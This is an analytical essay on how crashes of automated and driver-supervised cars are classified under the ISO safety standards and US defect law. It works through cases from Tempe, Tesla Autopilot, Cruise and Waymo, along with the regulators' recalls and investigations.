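*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* cites an analysis of reports that companies testing automated cars filed with California's motor vehicle department. The analysis linked most disengagements to learned perception and to decision and control systems, but did not clearly separate faults from insufficiencies. A developer therefore could not tell directly from such data how often insufficiencies arise on the road.

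### How long can the software be wrong?

Another limitation of ISO's chain for learned software is that it does not describe how errors develop over time. A missed detection is often harmless if it is brief, but not if it lasts long. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore added time to the chain in their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). Its central concept is the hazardous error sequence, a series of errors over time that together cause hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, for example by the total time an obstacle goes undetected as the car approaches.

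An average error rate is not enough to judge whether a detector is safe. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 2 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷, so a collision is unlikely. But if the same 2 per cent comes from a few people with an unusual appearance, the detector may miss such a person in every frame and is likely to cause a collision.

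In the Tempe crash, the software could have made wrong predictions for roughly 3.4 seconds and still stopped the car in time. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Stopping within Uber's braking limits took about 42 m, and the car was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software took 4.4 seconds after detection to recognise an emergency. Immediate full braking would have stopped the car in about 21 m, which would have raised the limit to about 4.5 seconds. These estimates ignore the delay before the brakes take hold and treat Herzberg as standing still at the point of impact.

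The sequence of errors was about a second too long for the car as Uber had configured it, but just short enough for a car that could immediately brake at full force. The perception errors would have been the same in both cars, so a developer can't judge whether a classifier is good enough without knowing what the rest of the car will do with its output.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also propose a method, MoSAFE, that works backwards from hazardous behaviour to the error patterns that could cause it. The developer sets a limit on how often each pattern may occur. This gives a better basis for approving a classifier than a single error rate, and largely avoids the question of whether one wrong label is a malfunction. Their case study is an automated speed control that brakes for a stationary vehicle, which is simpler than braking for a person crossing from the side. Their paper leaves out misuse,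 so STEAM does not refine the operator's branch of the chain.

### AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

In 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the two older standards to AI in road vehicles. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), it defines an AI system as anything that uses at least one AI model, from a single component to a whole item, such as a complete driving function. If Uber's classifier was a learned model, the term could apply to the classifier alone or to the whole ADS that used its labels.

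Developers use the document together with the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it and ISO 26262 to software that estimates a battery's charge, but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. A car that has to recognise pedestrians would need all three.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, safety requirements for an AI system can come from a definition of its possible inputs, from safety analyses and from functional insufficiencies found during operation. The definition of inputs would have been the most useful in Tempe. If Uber had written down that people push bicycles across roads at night, its engineers could have checked whether the training and test data contained enough examples. But someone would still have had to think of the case, as with the missing crossing goal.

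*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* identifies a larger gap in the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into target error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for Level 3 and above but describes the method only vaguely.

The framework illustrates one approach with a car that has three different types of sensor and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their errors are independent, the estimated chance that the combined system misses a pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Demonstrating this by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters in which the car stops successfully, 100 times as many as in the sensor tests.

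The saving depends on independence, and the Tempe crash shows how that assumption could fail. Radar and lidar had both registered Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, so a vote would have confirmed that something was there. It might still have failed to identify her as a pedestrian, because a person walking beside a bicycle could confuse several classifiers in the same way.

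## How have crashes of driver-supervised cars been classified?

ISO's standards are voluntary, but a carmaker in the United States must recall a car that has a safety-related defect. Congress wrote the definition of a defect in 1966, long before cars had software. In the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the term includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". This definition is circular and doesn't specify how badly a car must perform to be defective. The nearest thing to a test is the statute's concept of motor vehicle safety, which is based on protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. Once a manufacturer has to notify owners of a defect, the U.S. Code's *49 USC 30120* requires it to repair or replace the car, or refund the price, without charge.

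Under ISO 26262, an engineer looks for malfunctioning behaviour by comparing the car with its design intent. NHTSA considers whether the car poses more risk than the public should have to accept, so it can find a defect in a car that does what its designers intended. A worn chip is a fault, but it is not a safety-related defect unless it creates an unreasonable risk.

Misuse does not rule out a defect either. In a 1975 decision about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that an unreasonable risk from foreseeable abuse by owners may be a safety-related defect. A design can therefore be defective if it does too little to prevent indirect misuse, such as a supervising driver's inattention.

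### Three fatal Autopilot crashes

Autopilot is Tesla's name for adaptive cruise control combined with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they form a Level 2 system.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across its path. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no mechanical failure and no record that the car had detected the truck. Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

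NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the Tesla's AEB was not suited to detecting the side of a crossing trailer. The system would brake only if the camera and radar agreed. The camera's software had been trained to recognise vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, and the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla.

The limits of the design are a little less clear than this suggests. According to the NTSB, the cruise control could also brake for an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify, if the radar detected it too. A trailer across the road is surely such an object. One could therefore argue that the car malfunctioned because it failed to do something it was designed to do, though neither agency argued this.

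The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had displayed a warning seven times and sounded a chime six times. NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a car travels about 230 m in that time, and it could have stopped in about 60 m with the braking that police measured in Tempe. On these rough figures, an attentive driver would have had about five seconds to react.

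Tesla's manual described Autosteer as suitable only for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions, but the software classified it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed Autopilot to drive there at up to 90 mph.

A very similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Model 3 travelling at 69 mph went under a semitrailer crossing its path at about 11 mph, killing the car's driver. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked, according to IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*. Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash* reports that the driver switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before impact, and that the car detected no hands on the wheel for nearly eight seconds before the crash.

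Better hands-on warnings would probably not have helped in so short a time. Tesla's September 2016 software allowed at least two minutes at highway speed with no hands on the wheel before the first alert, and even a much shorter interval could have been too long. Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would have helped more.

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered itself left out of its lane and into a gore area, the paved wedge between a motorway and its exit ramp. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The table gives the causes from the NTSB's Williston report and from its case pages for Mountain View (*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*) and Delray Beach (*Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor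 Semitrailer*).

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors in the car's design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williston | Truck driver did not give way; car driver was inattentive through overreliance on automation | Allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance |
| Mountain View | Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations"; driver did not respond because of distraction, probably by a phone game, and overreliance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver |
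| Delray Beach | Truck driver did not give way; car driver was inattentive through overreliance on automation | Allowed disengagement; Tesla did not limit use to the intended conditions |

The NTSB included Autopilot's steering in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash but left the errors of Uber's software out of that of the Tempe crash. It does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Uber's car failed to avoid someone crossing the road, whereas the Tesla was in a safe lane until Autopilot steered it out.

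Mountain View is also the best of the three counterexamples to a malfunction-based definition. A defender of that definition can say that a truck driver created the danger at Williston and Delray Beach, and that Autopilot only failed to remove it. That defence is not available for Mountain View, where the car left its lane by itself. The defender could instead call the steering a malfunction, since Autosteer exists to keep the car in its lane. The phrase "system limitations" suggests that the NTSB saw a limit of the design rather than a departure from it, but is too vague to settle the point.

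### Why NHTSA found no defect in 2017

NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation seven weeks after the Williston crash. It described the possible problem as automatic emergency braking (AEB) or Autopilot systems that "may not function as designed". It closed the case in January 2017 after finding no defect in design or performance and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed.

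Much of NHTSA's reasoning compared Tesla with other carmakers. The agency surveyed a dozen of them, and none had designed its AEB to brake for crossing vehicles. In track tests, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a crossing target. An earlier research project had reached the same result and warned that braking for such vehicles could increase false activations. These findings show that Tesla had not fallen behind its competitors, but they do not show that the risk was reasonable, because all manufacturers' cars could share an unreasonable risk.

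NHTSA also examined the driver's role. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep, and built in a series of warnings. After the crash, Tesla added a "strike out", which withdrew Autopilot for the rest of the drive if a driver kept ignoring the warnings. NHTSA thought these measures appeared to address the unreasonable risk from misuse.

It also calculated that crashes in which airbags inflated fell by almost 40 per cent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure is weak evidence about Autopilot, because it includes all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. Only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before the installation.

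The NTSB finished its own investigation that September and was less satisfied with the warnings. It considered torque on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention because drivers can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked manufacturers to find a better measure and to limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. Fortune (2019) reported that two years later Tesla had not responded, while the NTSB had classed other carmakers' responses as acceptable.

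### The 2023 recall

NHTSA investigated Autopilot again in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. The BBC's *Tesla Autopilot design 'led to' crash* describes how one such crash happened in January 2018. A Tesla was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated into the space, detected the fire engine about half a second before impact and hit it at about 30 mph. Nobody was hurt. By June 2022 the investigation covered 830,000 cars, and NHTSA had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, according to Fortune (2022).

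The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for instance because the evidence was insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or to hit less hard. These crashes killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car left the road where its tyres had little grip, often in the wet.
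- In 111, the driver's own steering had switched off Autosteer, apparently without the driver intending or noticing it, and the car left the road.

Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19. In a set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These drivers had been passing Tesla's attention checks.

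On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as Autosteer controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recalled component was every earlier version of Autosteer, and Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of the cars had the defect. It gave no cause. A manufacturer recalling cars for a bad batch of brake parts, by contrast, could name the parts and estimate how many were bad.

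Tesla stated that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA later wrote that its analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Tesla and NHTSA agreed on a description of the defect, but apparently not on the argument for it.

### What changed between 2017 and 2023

The legal concept of a defect hardly changed. NHTSA's 2017 report already cited the 1975 ruling on foreseeable abuse, and a footnote added that manufacturers must "design with the inattentive driver in mind". Tesla's software changed many times, but NHTSA saw the same pattern of crashes across all models and hardware versions.

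The evidence changed much more. In 2017, most of the crashes that NHTSA examined had developed in less than three or four seconds, and it considered distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", so the Williston driver looked exceptional. By 2024, drivers had had at least five seconds to respond in more than half of the frontal crashes with usable data.

NHTSA also looked at more of the system in 2024 than in 2017. It had first assessed the brakes and the driver warnings more or less separately and accepted each. Now it objected to combining weak checks on the driver with a system that took over much of the driving and was easy to switch on. In 2017 it treated the name "Autopilot" as outside its investigation, but in 2024 it thought the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla also no longer matched its competitors. NHTSA called it an "industry outlier",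 partly because Autosteer resisted a driver's attempts to steer and switched off when the driver persisted, while the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

A July 2023 crash in Warrenton, Virginia, shows the difference. A Model Y on a rural highway struck the side of a turning tractor-trailer, much as the Model S had at Williston. The 2017 analysis had treated braking for crossing traffic as outside the system's expected capabilities and had found no defect. In 2024 the agency cited the Warrenton crash as an example of why a system with such limits needs an attentive driver.

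The new evidence does not show that cars using Autopilot crashed more often than other cars, or than cars using other Level 2 systems. Tesla received automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device had fired, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police involve an airbag. NHTSA therefore relied partly on the circumstances of each crash. Even if Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused, that would not make its risk reasonable if better monitoring could have avoided some of those crashes and kept the benefit.

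NHTSA does not treat every shortfall in performance as a defect. In July 2026 it closed an inquiry into 695,000 Teslas that slowed unexpectedly, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Unwanted braking is closer to an ordinary malfunction than Autopilot's behavior in the Williston crash. But NHTSA's threshold depends on risk, so it can recall a car that works as designed and take no action on one that brakes when it shouldn't.

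### Whether the remedy worked

Tesla's remedy was a software update that enlarged the alerts on some models, checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Away from highways, it also made the attention checks stricter as the car approached traffic controls. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Autopilot be confined to the roads for which Tesla intended it, but the update did not do this. The junction at Williston had no traffic signals for the Tesla's direction of travel, so the stricter checks might not have applied there.

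NHTSA opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), on the day it closed the old one. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, spread across all three groups. It is hard to judge the remedy's effect from 20 crashes among some two million cars without knowing how far they were driven, and no update could prevent all such crashes.

In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla that the agency's test centre had covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. One measure against accidental disengagement cancelled cruise control as well as Autosteer when the driver steered, so that the car would slow noticeably. But owners of cars already on the road had to turn this option on themselves and could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also asked why the recall did not include the separate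 updates Tesla had released to prevent skidding on wet roads and certain high-speed lane collisions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way neither agency does. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn of its dangers. The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla.

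The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. It argued that the driver alone was to blame and that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

Neither theory of liability required proof that the car had departed from its design, because a design-defect claim concerns the design itself and a failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company told people about it. The jury could hold the driver mostly responsible and still find the car defective, whereas NHTSA's decisions are all or nothing. However, one verdict on one set of facts is weak evidence of how other juries would decide, and it does not bind NHTSA.

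### Tesla's reply that the driver is responsible

Tesla has answered most of these findings by pointing to the driver's responsibility. Its recall report calls the driver "the operator of the vehicle", responsible for watching the road and intervening. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said the crash could have happened only if the driver, Walter Huang, was not paying attention, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Tesla's web page about the recall is titled *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*.

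There are good reasons for this view. Tesla warned drivers in the manual, in a user agreement and in a message each time they switched on Autosteer. The NTSB included the driver's inattention in the probable cause of all three fatal crashes above. Huang also had a better warning than a manual could give, because Autopilot had steered left near the same spot days earlier and he had corrected it in time. He had told relatives that this had happened more than once.

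But a designer also has to consider how drivers will behave despite a warning. Tesla could hardly call this kind of inattention unforeseeable. It had considered the problem while developing Autopilot, and the NTSB cited research going back to 1993 that people are poor at passively monitoring automation. The NTSB later found the same problem of complacency in Tempe.

Tesla also had a practical alternative to measuring torque on the wheel. By 2017 Cadillac had announced a car with an infrared camera that tracked the position of the driver's head. The reply therefore seems a reasonable account of who could have prevented a particular crash, but a weak argument that the cars had no defect. It is even weaker for people outside the car, such as Benavides Leon, who had not agreed to anything and could not supervise the system.

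### BlueCruise and poor visibility

Driver-supervised cars can still crash when a camera monitors the driver. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved highways, uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB investigated both crashes. Two crashes are too few to judge camera monitoring in general, but they resemble the Tesla crashes into stopped vehicles that led to the 2021 investigation.

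NHTSA's current investigation of Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software concerns how well the car's cameras work in poor visibility. The software is also a Level 2 system, though it handles far more of the driving than Autopilot. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the news site Electrek, the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras in each crash. By July 2026 the investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

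Tesla stopped fitting forward radar to its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and relied on cameras instead. NHTSA has demanded material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which might show that the company knew the benefits of the radar it was removing, though the title alone proves little. The agency is also examining a 2024 change that turned the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound.

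Under ISO 21448, glare would be a triggering condition, and the camera's limited ability to handle it would be a performance insufficiency. Under the US statute, the same weakness could be a defect in performance. Tesla's usual reply is less convincing here than at Williston, where the truck was in plain view on a clear day. Glare and fog impair the driver's view as well as the camera's, so the human backup is least reliable when the car needs it. The driver also cannot easily tell how well the camera is working, which makes the alert more important.

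After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas in 2026, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). If that finding holds, the crash should be classified as ordinary driver error.

Outsiders cannot classify some crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped from its reports. A failed part, a false detection or a deliberate response to an inattentive driver could each stop a car in its lane, and only the failed part is clearly a fault. The NTSB warned in 2017 that nobody could independently analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's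 involvement.

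## How are driverless-car incidents classified when no part has failed?

In Tempe and in the Tesla crashes, investigators could name a person who should have been watching the road. A driverless taxi has no such person. If it injures someone while all its parts are working, a defender of the malfunction-based definition has to blame another road user or show that the car departed from its design. Driverless cars are therefore a better test of the definition, though remote staff can still be at fault for giving them bad advice.

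### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2021. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines and criticises the car's design.

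At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left pulled away from a green light. The pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the car's impact | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
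| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | Pedestrian leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops |
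| 1.83 | – | Car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | – | Software notices a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The Nissan's driver fled.

The driverless car had been tracking her for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own. The car did not brake when the Nissan hit her.

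Exponent's conclusions about the first impact are hard to reconcile. It wrote in its summary that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But it calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. The recorded speeds put the car about 23 m from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. It could have stopped in that distance with braking of less than 2 m/s², about as gentle as an ordinary stop at a traffic light.

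Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which adds up to more than the 2.9 seconds available. Like the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, this calculation overlooks that a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. A driver who reacted within about 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time, but that is at the quick end of Exponent's range, so its conclusion about human drivers is still fairly sound. It is less of an excuse for a computer, because fast reactions are a large part of the safety case for driverless cars.

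### A misjudged impact and a programmed pullover

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. It treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person, so unstable labels, a major factor in the Tempe crash, made no difference at this stage. But the software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Just before impact, she was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

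Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane and stop there after a side impact of this kind. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject the spot, so the car set off again one-twentieth of a second after stopping.

The car misjudged the impact because of a perception error, but Cruise had chosen the pullover as a response. The pullover was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that such a stop does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk, and argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, while the car was still pulling over, and could see and hear that it had hit someone. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism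 of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic influenced the design.

Waiting a few seconds seems a minor drawback. It would also have helped after other kinds of perception error, while better detection of side impacts helps only with this kind.

The car stopped dragging her because her legs held back one wheel, and software that monitors the car for malfunctions detected the mismatch with the other wheels. The software was in effect responding to a fault that the car did not have. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

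### Seven accounts of the cause

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driving systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes an update that would have kept the car where it was, but does not mention waiting for remote staff. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". NHTSA's summary of the recall called the problem a defect in the driving software.

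| Account | What it blames |
| --- | --- |
| San Francisco police | The Nissan's driver, as the party most at fault |
| Quinn Emanuel | The Nissan's driver for the accident; Cruise's leadership for the trouble with regulators |
| Exponent | The Nissan's collision for the first impact; the wrong finding of a side impact for the dragging, with the map as a contributing factor |
| Cruise's recall report | Software that may choose a pullover when this is "not the desired post-collision response" |
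| Official recall form | Nothing reported |
| NHTSA | A defect in the driving software |
| Koopman | Weak tracking and prediction, the decision to move after an impact, and the early removal of safety drivers |

Most of the disagreement comes from treating the crash as one event. The Nissan driver's actions are a good explanation for why the pedestrian was lying in the road, but not for why the Cruise car stopped and then drove on with her underneath. Quinn Emanuel had a narrower brief than the others, and its lawyers concentrated on Cruise not disclosing the dragging when it met California's motor vehicle department. The department had suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October partly for that reason.

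Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It was working for Cruise and relied on the company's data, though it also inspected the car. Koopman sees the finding as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. On that view, the dragging is a strong counterexample to a malfunction-based definition of a hazard, because the car itself caused the harm by following its rules.

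A defender could still point out that Cruise called the response "not the desired" one, which suggests a departure from design intent if intent means the purpose behind the rules. A better argument is that the map recorded the lane edge wrongly, which is an error as ISO 26262 defines the term. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still on that street. But a correct map would not have helped after the same misjudgement in an inner lane, where the car would have tried to pull over anyway. The map error therefore explains this dragging better than it explains the hazard.

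Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 5 to 39 per cent, so the collision was unlikely but plausible. Whether the rate is tolerable depends partly on the size of the fleet. NHTSA put the mileage of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, at about two million miles a week in late 2025. At that mileage, Cruise's rate would mean one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

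### Waymo's towed truck, utility pole and gates

Waymo's recalls involve far less harm than the Cruise crash, but they show more clearly how companies describe such problems to the regulator.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, identifies the defect as software that may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo's remedy was new software, and it called the situation exceptionally rare.

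The following May, an empty taxi pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
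- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo updated both the software and the map. It said the update would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the map had not met them in the alley. A map that departs from its specification is an ordinary systematic fault. The low damage score looks more like a limit of capability, and by Waymo's account the collision would not have happened without both. One incident can therefore fall under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

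Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and describes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It attributes the collisions to the software but leaves open whether the problem lay in detecting the barriers, responding to them, or both. Waymo had identified such collisions as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024. The remedy was a software release that Waymo said "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting barriers, but the company did not give a collision rate before or after the update.

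### Stopped school buses

US states generally require drivers to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry that October after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars could move off while waiting for a stopped school bus. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature caused no known trouble with stopped buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a bus, its software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off.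 The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

This is the closest of Waymo's four cases to an ordinary software fault. It arrived with a particular release, affected every car running that release, and had a mechanism that engineers could identify. But every part may have met its specification. The feature for priority vehicles did what Waymo had built it to do with the predictions it received. The update stopped the software from ranking a move out of the way above the need to stay put. Waymo left the form's cause field blank, although the description above it nearly identifies one.

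Waymo finished updating its cars' software on 17 November 2025 and said that the update made them better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary findings on a later incident in Austin. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has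 not yet determined the probable cause.

The preliminary findings do not mention the mistake described in the recall, in which the car determines that it is in the way, so the update could have fully corrected that mistake without preventing this incident. The person in Michigan who gave the wrong answer is not solely responsible, because Waymo designed a system that requested help with a bus it had already stopped for, then acted on one reply while the bus was presumably still visible on its cameras.

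On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy works. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo had finished the software update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, adds that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

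Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not end the behaviour, but it may have made it less frequent. Waymo had deployed the August release widely by mid-September, about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the update. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85 per cent of them would have come after the update. A smaller majority could therefore reflect a real improvement, although school holidays and changes in fleet size complicate the comparison. Outsiders cannot tell whether the update helped without NHTSA's total and the dates of the incidents.

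### What makes passing a bus hazardous?

A hazard is a potential source of harm, so it can exist without a collision. Waymo acknowledged in its filing that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision compared with staying stopped. It added that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional.

That helps with children the car can see, but a bus hides children who are about to cross in front of it. According to Exponent, the Cruise car needed about 21.5 feet (6.6 m) to stop from 18.4 mph, even if it commanded the brakes at once. If a child steps out closer than that to a car at a similar speed, the car can't stop in time, however good its sensors are, and avoiding a collision depends on steering or luck. The duty to stay stopped protects children because a stopped car doesn't need to react to them.

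NHTSA reports that on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. According to Waymo, the child had minor injuries. The collision shows that working sensors don't remove the danger of hitting a child who appears suddenly. It isn't enough to conclude that the car drove badly, since a careful human might have hit the child too.

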